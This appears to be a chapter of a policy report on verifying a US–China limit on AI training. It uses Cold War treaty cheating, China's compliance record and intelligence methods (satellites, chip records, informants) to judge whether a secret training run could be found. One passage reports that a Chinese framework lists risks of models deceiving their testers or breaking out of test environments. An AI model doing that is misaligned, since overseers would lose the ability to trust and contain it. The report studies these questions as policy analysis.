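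| Soviet germ programme | None under the treaty | In breach from 1975; scale known in 1989 | Private protests, then visits | A large arsenal, never used in war |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | Begun 1981–82; found in 1983 | Six years of diplomatic pressure | None |
| INF eliminations, 1988–91 | Inspectors and satellites | SS-23s abroad, revealed in 1990 | Accusation of bad faith | Little or none |
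| Russia's 9M729 | Intelligence only; inspectors left in 2001 | Begun by mid-2000s; announced in 2014 | US withdrawal in 2019 | A deployed missile |
| START and New START | Inspectors until 2020 | Central limits kept while inspections ran | Disputes over procedure | None known |

### Do autocracies cheat, or do states cheat where they can?

The Soviet germ programme fits both the view that autocracies cheat and the view that any state cheats when monitoring is weak and the potential gain is large. Comparing one government's behaviour under different kinds of monitoring helps to tell the two explanations apart.

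Between 1988 and 1991 Gorbachev's government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while it continued to break the germ weapons ban, which had no inspectors. His officials briefed him on the germ weapons programme. Between 2011 and 2019 Russia kept to New START's limits, which were inspected, and broke the INF Treaty, which no longer was. In both periods Moscow largely kept the limits that inspectors were checking and broke the ones they weren't, so its record doesn't fit the view that autocracies simply cheat.

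These comparisons do not prove that inspections made states comply, because governments accept inspections more readily for limits they already intend to keep. The same selection problem weakens statistical studies of treaties. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and remove the American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In 2011, Russia had many ageing missiles to retire and might have stayed below New START's limits without the treaty.

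The germ weapons ban is the critics' best evidence that the type of government matters. The United States and Britain faced no inspectors either, and nobody has shown that they kept arsenals of germ weapons after 1975. The secret American projects of the late 1990s were tiny compared with Biopreparat. But Nixon had given up these weapons before the treaty because he thought they had little military value, so the United States gave up little by complying. Weimar Germany is the only democracy among these cases that badly wanted a prohibited capability, and it cheated. However, its civilian leaders barely controlled the army, and the victors had imposed the treaty it broke, so its case is only weak evidence of how Washington would behave.

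The Krasnoyarsk radar counts against the idea that states cheat only where monitoring is weak. The Soviet government expected the Americans to find the radar, and built it anyway. In the earlier model of cheating, a violator loses its gain on discovery, but a finished radar would have worked just as well after a satellite had photographed it. Soviet leaders were betting on a mild reaction, much as German leaders did in the 1920s when they continued violations that the victors already knew about. A better explanation is that states cheat when they want the gain and expect to escape either detection or punishment. A closed political system makes it easier to escape detection, so it raises the risk of cheating without making it certain.

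The critics' choice of cases exaggerates that risk. Koch and colleagues admit that all four of their case studies involve violations, but reply that agreements nobody violated are rare. This reply puts an undisclosed batch of missiles in the same category as a secret weapons programme of 60,000 people. In another of their cases, Saddam Hussein's Iraq lied to United Nations inspectors for years, yet after the 2003 invasion American forces found that it had destroyed almost all its prohibited weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

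Whether inspectors could detect a breach of an AI limit depends largely on what is limited. A forbidden training run could be hidden in a data centre that also serves paying customers, much as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat's germ weapons work among ordinary drug factories. A limit on the number of chips at declared sites would be closer to New START's limits on missiles, since inspectors could count the chips, although chips are far easier to move and conceal than long-range missiles.

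## How has China kept its commitments, and could it bind its own AI companies?

China has kept some international commitments, kept others late, and probably broken at least one on purpose. After scientists exposed banned emissions from Chinese factories in 2018, the government ended most of them by 2019. It usually changes its trade policies when the World Trade Organization rules against them, though sometimes years after the deadline. American officials accuse it of abandoning a 2015 promise about commercial hacking, and suspect it of secret weapons work. The Communist Party could probably make China's AI companies obey a limit faster than Washington could make American ones obey. But China's binding AI rules apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory trains but never releases.

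### Banned gas in the foam factories

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, became the largest recipient of money from the treaty's fund, and met its deadlines, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024). The 1987 treaty required developing countries to phase out CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to expand insulating foam, by 2010.

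In May 2018 scientists reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen half as fast since 2013 as in the previous decade. Somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The evidence suggested that the gas was coming from East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then tested chemical samples bought online from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in the mixtures used to make rigid foam. The group thought that manufacturers had secretly gone back to the banned gas because the phase-out of a legal substitute from 2013, together with tougher building standards, had raised the substitute's price.

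China's delegation initially denounced the group's report as baseless and its methods as illegal when the treaty's members met that July. Officials had looked into all 19 companies the group named. They said they had found no evidence against nine, were still investigating another nine, and were waiting for test results on the last. By November they had reported inspections of 1,172 companies and admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak".

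The Chinese government gave the other members the details in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). The environment ministry had demolished a secret CFC-11 factory behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and two more in idle workshops in Henan. It fined six foam companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000. It also sent inspectors to all 16 plants that make CFC-11's main ingredient, carbon tetrachloride, as a by-product, and ordered such plants to install meters. Ten chemical companies set up a hotline that paid 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for tips.

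Scientists could check the result without relying on Chinese officials, because monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan pick up air from eastern China. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that the region's annual emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the 2008–2012 average of 7,200 tonnes. Stephen Montzka, who led the team that discovered the problem, called it "a major test of the Montreal Protocol", and the treaty appeared to have passed, according to CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado.

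The official account leaves much unexplained. Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three factories, less than half of one per cent of a single year's excess emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency's 2021 briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, criticised Chinese enforcement data for the same reason. Park and colleagues also found that emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so some producers may have stopped before the crackdown began. Foam made during the years of excess emissions may contain up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas, which will leak out slowly.

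Yang attributes the violation to weak enforcement. China had consolidated the legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals into about 50 companies that regulators inspected often, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms, and inspectors had neither the equipment nor the procedures to look for a gas they thought had been eliminated. This last point is not entirely convincing, because by the first half of 2018 Chinese authorities had found 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. They knew some companies were cheating, but either did not realise how many or did not try hard to find out.

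The episode is good evidence that China can correct a violation by small companies once foreigners expose it. But nobody has shown that leaders in Beijing approved the violation, and they had little to gain from it, so it is weak evidence of how China would handle a secret violation that its leaders valued.

Later measurements are mixed. Ma, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) that China had phased out CFC-12, a related gas. But HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create while making a refrigerant, is a new problem. Treaty members must destroy it as far as practicable. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues estimated in their *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (2025) that eastern China released 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while the government reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. These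 emissions are harder to blame on small hidden workshops, because the refrigerant comes from an established industry that the government already regulates.

Democracies under-report HFC-23 too. The same panel estimated that Britain, Germany, France and four of their neighbours together released about 150 tonnes, but their latest official reports listed roughly 20. The uncertainties are large, but these countries reported about as small a share of their estimated emissions as China did. China's quantities were larger, because it produced 79 per cent of the HFC-23 that factories worldwide reported generating that year.

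### Trade rulings

Trade disputes are more public than factory emissions and involve more money. Since China joined the WTO in December 2001, other members have brought about fifty complaints against it, and it has rarely defied a final ruling openly. In 2012, for example, the United States, the European Union and Japan complained about Chinese export quotas on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China lost its appeal in August 2014 and dropped the quotas within months.

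China has sometimes been slow to comply, and it can benefit from the delay. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled that China discriminated against foreign payment-card companies. China promised to comply by July 2013, but no foreign network got a licence to process domestic payments until American Express did in June 2020. By then Chinese consumers had moved to the payment apps of Alibaba and Tencent. The WTO generally orders governments to change their rules but not to compensate for past harm, so China kept the benefit of the delay.

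American officials complain more broadly that China subsidises favoured industries and pressures foreign companies to hand over technology by methods that leave no written rule to challenge. These companies often stay silent because they fear losing the Chinese market. Some of this conduct breaks WTO rules and some falls outside them, so a count of formal rulings makes China look more compliant than its trading partners think it is.

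China also missed a public trade target. In January 2020 it promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, calculated that it bought less than 60 per cent of the agreed total. The pandemic disrupted trade in both years, but the targets would have been hard to meet anyway.

The United States also has a poor record at the WTO. In 2020 a WTO panel found that President Trump's first tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. Washington appealed, but the appeals body could no longer hear cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges. Dodge and Hochberg infer from China's conduct in trade that it would cheat on AI. China's WTO cases only weakly support that inference, since they mostly show that China complies after it loses and delays when delay is profitable.

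### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The case closest to a secret AI project is the promise that Xi and President Obama made in Washington on 25 September 2015. Each said that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies compete. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, such as Chinese hackers' theft of the personnel records of some 22 million people from the US government.

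The number of known intrusions was falling by then. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed operated from China. It counted more than 60 active break-ins a month into the networks of companies and other organisations in early 2013, and fewer than 10 a month by the spring of 2016.

Most of the fall came before the promise, and it is disputed whether the promise caused it. FireEye dated the start of the fall to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. In the weeks before the summit, Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. This kind of pressure may explain both the fall and Xi's willingness to make the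 promise.

Part of the decline that FireEye measured may also have come from hackers becoming harder to detect. FireEye could count only the break-ins that somebody noticed, and much of the hacking moved from military units, which had been careless, to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, which were better at hiding.

Any restraint China showed did not last. American prosecutors later alleged that employees of Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, stole commercial files from the navigation company Trimble in the winter after the summit. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to break into technology companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations.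 By 2018 relations had badly deteriorated and the United States had begun a trade war, so Beijing had less to lose by breaking the agreement than in 2015.

If the American charges are right, the state itself broke this promise. Experts still disagree about how far China complied in the first two years, which is the most discouraging part of this record for an AI agreement. The most encouraging part is that break-ins fell when the United States threatened specific penalties.

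### Suspicions about weapons

American accusations about Chinese weapons are more serious and harder to check. In its 2024 report on arms-control compliance, the State Department said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated an earlier biological weapons programme, as the Biological Weapons Convention requires. China says it never had an offensive programme. The department also said it could not certify China's compliance with the ban on chemical weapons, because of research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people.

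These findings do not amount to a claim that China has such weapons. Inspectors under the chemical weapons ban have visited Chinese industrial sites hundreds of times without reporting a hidden arsenal, although they choose mainly among sites that China has declared. The biological weapons convention has no inspectors, so a suspicion of this sort can last for decades.

The United States made a more definite charge in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled the shock to hide it. China has observed a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1996, and called the accusation groundless. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests said it could not tell what had caused two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, that a station in Kazakhstan recorded that day. China and the United States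 have both signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it.

The State Department is not a neutral judge of a rival, and much of its evidence is secret. Even so, its findings fit a pattern in the other cases. Doubts about China's compliance are greatest where outsiders cannot check, and it is impossible to say how many of them are justified.

### Cheating from above and evasion from below

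An American official who discovered a forbidden training run in China would need to know whether Beijing had ordered it or a company had hidden it from the government, perhaps with the help of a provincial official who wanted a local champion. The harm would be the same either way, but the remedy would differ. If a company had deceived Beijing, Washington could pass on the evidence and Beijing might shut the company down. If Beijing had ordered the run, sharing the evidence would mainly help it hide its violations better.

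Local evasion is a problem in China. The central government judges local officials largely by growth and by targets it sets for them, which gives them reasons to protect companies and falsify figures. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an deceived the central government by stuffing cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to make the air look cleaner. Courts later sent several people to prison for it.

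It is not always clear whether China has broken a commitment. In 2000 it promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States accused Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman, of supplying parts for Iran's missiles, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged him with using front companies to evade sanctions on his sales to Iran. Washington complained about Li for years, and he stayed free. Beijing may not have ordered his sales, but it chose to tolerate them when it had the evidence and left him in business.

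China's ban on Bitcoin mining is probably the best guide to what would happen to a limit on computing. Miners run warehouses full of specialised chips that use enormous amounts of electricity. In May 2021 the central government ordered a crackdown, and provinces cut off the miners' power within weeks. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from about 44 per cent that May to zero in July. By September it was back at 22 per cent, apparently because miners had learned to hide. (The estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so neither the zero nor the recovery is exact.)

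No American government could have closed an industry the size of China's Bitcoin mining in two months without a fight in the courts. But despite China's very powerful police, a fifth of the world's mining continued there after the ban. A large AI training run would be harder to hide than scattered mining machines, since 40,000 advanced chips in one place would draw something like 60 megawatts and the local power company would know about them. To hide the run, a company would need help from provincial officials, who would be risking their careers if Beijing really wanted the limit kept.

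Beijing's reaction to a tip is therefore informative. In the CFC-11 case, the campaign group gave the Chinese authorities its list of companies in June and early July 2018, and the authorities had demolished two secret factories by the end of July. But a government can stage raids for show, and the small seizures would have looked suspicious if scientists had not independently measured the fall in emissions. Scientists could not check a crackdown on AI training in the same way, because a training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

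### What Chinese regulators can demand of AI companies

China has regulated AI earlier and in more detail than the United States. Its main binding rules on chatbots and similar systems are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of 2023. A company whose service to the public could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can inspect training data and algorithms and have a service suspended. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the Indian Express in September that these duties fall on a company because it offers a service to the public. The measures expressly exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

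Because of that exclusion, a Chinese laboratory could train a model at twice an agreed cap without breaking any of these measures if it used the model only for its own research or gave it only to the armed forces. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download may not clearly count as a public service either, and many leading Chinese developers release their models that way.

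Of China's 2026 documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 deals most directly with the dangers of frontier AI, but it is not binding. The framework, from a national standards committee, lists the risks that models will improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. Neither the framework nor American law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a laboratory.

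| Instrument | Status | What it covers | Would it stop a secret training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public | No, if nobody offers the model to the public |
| Rules on labelling AI-generated content (2025) | Binding | Text, images, audio and video | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Frontier risks, including during training | No |
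| Guide to deploying AI agents (July 2026) | Guidance | Companies that use agents | No |
| Guide to developing AI agents (draft, September 2026) | Guidance, still under consultation | Companies that build agents | No |

The government's power over companies goes beyond written rules. Officials can refuse a data centre land, electricity or a licence, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in some technology companies. Many companies also have a party committee. Wang describes how the authorities barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, then blocked the sale. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told leading technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. If party leaders decided to enforce a cap on training runs, they could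 summon the heads of perhaps a dozen companies and give the order the same day.

China's crackdown on CFC-11 suggests how it might enforce limits on its AI companies. Inspectors could not watch every foam maker, so they watched the few plants that produced the main ingredient of CFC-11. Regulators could similarly monitor advanced chips and large data centres, because far fewer companies own them than write software.

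None of these regulators is independent of the people it might need to restrain. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, and the same leadership set a goal in 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A regulator that found a forbidden project could report it to the leadership. But if the leadership had approved the project, the regulator would have no court to turn to and no legislature that could force disclosure, and inspectors could leave that project alone while enforcing the cap on everyone else.

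The CFC-11 hotline has the same weakness. It offered factory workers up to 500,000 yuan for informing on their employers, a stronger incentive than California's law gives AI engineers. But the reports went to the industry and the government, so the hotline would be useless against a violation the government had ordered. Central control makes it harder for companies to evade a limit but increases the risk that the state will cheat, which is what critics of an AI agreement mainly worry about.

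### Does Beijing want limits?

Chinese leaders often speak in favour of international rules on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, collects the most encouraging examples. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned against reckless competition among countries. The institute picked statements that suit its campaign, and none of them commits China to any specific limit.

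China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and several of its experts seem sincerely worried about catastrophe. But the association mainly represents China abroad. It does not test Chinese models itself, though some of its members do, and Singer and colleagues think the government backs it largely because China wants to take part in international discussions.

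Chinese scholars who favour cooperation propose modest steps. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggest expert talks, channels for reporting accidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Neither Xiao nor Sun suggests a cap on AI training. Sun writes that verification problems and a lack of trust make deeper military cooperation difficult for now, a view close to that of American sceptics.

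The Chinese government's spending and planning suggest that it wants to move quickly on AI. Xi called in 2025 for a national effort to apply AI across the economy, and Singer and colleagues describe growth as the leadership's immediate priority, with safety second. Beijing also rejected Amodei's call to pace AI development, though Zhao notes that the Foreign Ministry took no position on any particular way of slowing down. It is unknown how Beijing would respond to an offer that came without chip controls.

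China's early compliance with a limit on AI would be weak evidence of its intentions, because its companies are behind American ones. Suppose both countries cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations when the largest run a Chinese company can manage is 5 × 10²⁵. The cap would restrict American companies immediately, but it wouldn't restrict Chinese companies until their largest run had doubled. Until then, Beijing would have good reason to sign and comply. Its compliance would be more informative once Chinese companies had enough chips to exceed the cap.

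## How much could outside intelligence see of a Chinese violation?

American intelligence would have a good chance of finding a large undeclared data centre in China, but would be much less likely to learn that a declared one had trained a forbidden model between ordinary jobs. Satellites, intercepted messages and informants can be used for both tasks without Beijing's consent or any help from Chinese journalists or courts. This weakens the critics' argument about Chinese secrecy, but only if several methods work at once, and a careful government could defeat some of them with a single precaution.

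### Buildings and electricity

In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute searched commercial satellite pictures of the desert near Yumen, in north-west China, and found 119 missile silos under construction that the government had never announced. A data centre is harder to recognise than a field of silos, but a large one gives off a lot of heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors.

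*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this to estimate how small a site satellites could find. Ten thousand H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. The paper also cites an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below that size. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

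A training run at the 10²⁶ cap would use 40,000 chips, well above that line. But the line comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

Infrared pictures can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate both ordinary and infrared satellite imagery as usable within a year, with no major technical obstacle. They have little confidence in these ratings, which assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. They also doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements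 on AI*, are more sceptical and treat satellite pictures only as a supplement, because a determined state can get around them.

Electricity records would show a large, steady load day and night, but a Chinese utility would have to hand them over or an American agency would have to steal them. Analysts outside China can still photograph substations and transmission lines. A state could avoid the grid altogether, however. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

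China could also put the chips underground, inside a factory or under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judge an undersea site less likely than the other two. Seawater would cool the chips, and satellites would probably not detect the warmth except in shallow, calm water, but repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and technicians fix many such faults by unplugging or cleaning a cable. Laying the power cable would also require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships in the world, which outsiders can usually track. An underground site has neither problem. Intelligence agencies have ways of detecting underground construction, but these would not show on their own whether a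 tunnel held a data centre.

### Chips, money and careers

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can split training between sites. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the specialised memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. All these companies are based outside China, so the United States and its allies can demand their sales records without asking Beijing.

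Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying their owners. A 40,000-chip training run would need less than 4 per cent of those 1.12 million chips.

Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that it shows how little is known about the smuggling. The records also leave out chips that China makes itself, so they will become less useful as Chinese production grows.

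Payments could reveal a violation because 40,000 advanced chips cost about a billion dollars. Scher and Thiergart give financial intelligence the same high rating as satellites. It works best when a buyer uses foreign banks or front companies. Outsiders would find much less if a ministry paid a Chinese chipmaker in yuan from a secret budget.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks the people who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence service to follow many of their careers. The service could also learn from their publications. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific journals systematically for signs of nuclear work.

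Intelligence analysts can learn as much when researchers suddenly stop publishing as they can from a published paper. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. If thirty prominent Chinese researchers left their posts and stopped publishing within a few months, American analysts would want to know why. But they could easily misread the silence, because AI companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

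All these channels work best against big projects. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he calls work on that scale effectively undetectable. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will also need fewer chips, so negotiators will need to lower the limit just as it becomes harder to enforce with outside intelligence.

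### Intercepts and intrusions

Intercepted messages and hacked networks could show what the chips inside a declared data centre were doing, which satellites cannot. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network, copied internal files and read managers' emails. Similar access to an AI company might produce the log of a forbidden run or the order to start it.

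A state project could protect itself by keeping the data centre off the internet and giving orders face to face. Chinese companies have also had more than a decade to study what Snowden revealed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how large a site would have to be for these intelligence methods to find it, because the methods depend on traces that a careful violator can suppress.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. One layer is national intelligence, including hacking and interception, though they say its effectiveness is unclear. Much of the uncertainty comes from secrecy, since the agencies that know how well they can see into Chinese networks do not publish that information.

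### Whistleblowers in a closed state

Developing frontier AI takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, and these counts probably leave out the staff who built and maintained the data centres. Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the government picks a team of 30 instead, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Automation makes a team that small more realistic, because AI systems can do work that once needed engineers.

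A would-be informant in China needs a safe way to make contact. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the informant's computer is compromised or a camera can see the screen. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send all relevant staff to a building that the other side has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Beijing would have to agree to this, but a refusal would at least be public.

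Other measures need no Chinese consent. Scher proposes rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and asylum that extends to the informant's family. Similar US laws include one from 1949 that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred useful foreigners a year, with their immediate families, and one from 1992 that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. In May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to contact it.

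Offers of asylum help only those who can leave. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. A researcher who did get out might leave parents behind. Those caught spying risk a death sentence. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced a former engineer at a research institute to death for selling secrets to foreign intelligence.

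Interviews on neutral ground would face the same obstacles. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists outside Iraq and to bring the scientists' families out with them. The first scientists the inspectors asked to interview privately insisted on having an Iraqi official present, and the inspectors had interviewed nobody abroad by the time the United States invaded the following March.

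China has already destroyed one American network of informants. A 2017 *New York Times* investigation reported that China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. *Foreign Policy* later reported about 30 executions and blamed a flaw in the internet system that CIA officers used to contact their sources. A former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass secrets to China, but investigators disagreed about whether a traitor or the faulty system was mainly responsible for the losses.

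The same history is evidence that people inside the Chinese government do talk. The *Times* reported that before the losses, the CIA's information about the government's inner workings was the best it had been for years. In 2019 a member of the Chinese political establishment gave the newspaper 403 pages of internal documents about the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. An agreement could hardly depend on such leaks, which may come years late, as the defector Pasechnik's did in the Soviet case. But Chinese leaders planning a secret run could not be sure that no one would leak it.

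### Which channels would fail together?

Suppose that satellites, chip records, financial data, intercepts and informants each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of detection is 83 per cent. If whatever defeats one defeats them all, four of the channels add nothing and the figure stays at 30 per cent. (The 30 per cent is illustrative, since nobody outside the intelligence agencies has the data to estimate it.)

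China's most effective single precaution would be to use a data centre it had already declared. The buildings, chips and budget would all have a lawful explanation, so satellites, chip records and financial data would fail together. That would leave intercepts and informants, with a combined 51 per cent chance of detection. These could also fail together, because a small, loyal team that stays off the network is hard to bug and hard to recruit from. Informants could also all fail at once if they relied on one communications system, as the CIA's may have done.

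A careful violator would lower the odds of detection through every channel. Suppose half of all violators hide well, so that each channel has only a 10 per cent chance of catching them, and half hide badly, so that each has a 50 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent, but overall detection falls to 69 per cent, and to 41 per cent against those who hide well. A violation ordered by the Chinese state would probably be well hidden. In the earlier model of cheating, with a prize of 10 and a penalty of 5, detection had to reach 67 per cent to deter a violator. It would reach that level if the channels were independent, but not against a well-hidden project.

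Some precautions that block one channel of intelligence help another. Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre underground or under the sea needs specialist contractors and more accomplices, any of whom could become an informant. Channels can also reinforce one another, as they did with the detention camps in Xinjiang. When China denied in August 2018 that it was running re-education centres there, outside researchers had already matched construction tenders posted online by local governments to buildings in satellite pictures, and former detainees abroad had described what went on inside. But the camps held perhaps a million people, and a data centre would be far easier to hide.

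The chance of detection also depends on how long a violation lasts. If each channel has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a secret site that is built and run over two years, a violator who instead uses an existing data centre for three months gives analysts only an eighth of that time. At a constant rate of discovery, even five independent channels would together have only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the violation.

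More channels also produce more false alarms. Suppose analysts watch 500 innocent sites, and each channel wrongly flags 2 per cent of them. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, the United States would wrongly suspect about 48 sites. If it requires two channels to flag the same site, it would wrongly suspect about two, but its chance of catching a real violation would drop from 83 to 47 per cent. An American government would probably want alarms from at least two channels before accusing China of breaking a treaty.

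### What China can see of the United States

China could check much American conduct from public sources. Listed technology companies report their spending on data centres every quarter, and local authorities publish building and pollution permits. Neighbours and campaigners look even more closely. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, released aerial thermal images of the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the company had applied for a permit for only 15. Anyone in Beijing could download the images, but no American group could fly over a Chinese data centre to take similar ones.

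China also has satellites, hackers and spies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that openness, which critics see as a weakness, makes a democracy's promises more believable and so helps it reach agreements. If Chinese leaders can see that American companies are keeping to a cap, they have less reason to break it out of fear. American negotiators could also point to the imbalance in openness and ask for more access to China in return.

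American openness has less bargaining value than it seems to. China has no need to make concessions for information it already gets, and the United States could not credibly threaten to cut off that information by abolishing local permits or newspapers. It could trade access to places the public cannot see, above all classified programmes. China would also worry most about these places, since American openness offers little reassurance about an NSA data centre.

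Openness does not always persuade a suspicious rival. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) that open societies produce so much conflicting information that foreign observers can pick out whatever confirms their fears. A Chinese analyst could read a senator's call to beat China at AI as policy and dismiss a company's compliance report as propaganda. Soviet biological weapons scientists also kept believing in a secret American programme.

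### Proof that other countries can check

An intelligence agency may be certain of a violation but unable to prove it to anyone else. Publishing an intercepted message shows China which network to secure, and publishing an informant's report may get the informant killed. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, but did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or explain how Russia had disguised the tests until late 2018. NATO's members did not formally endorse the accusation until December 2018.

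Governments also remember February 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The claim rested heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. Rewards for whistleblowers could attract more people like him, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report.

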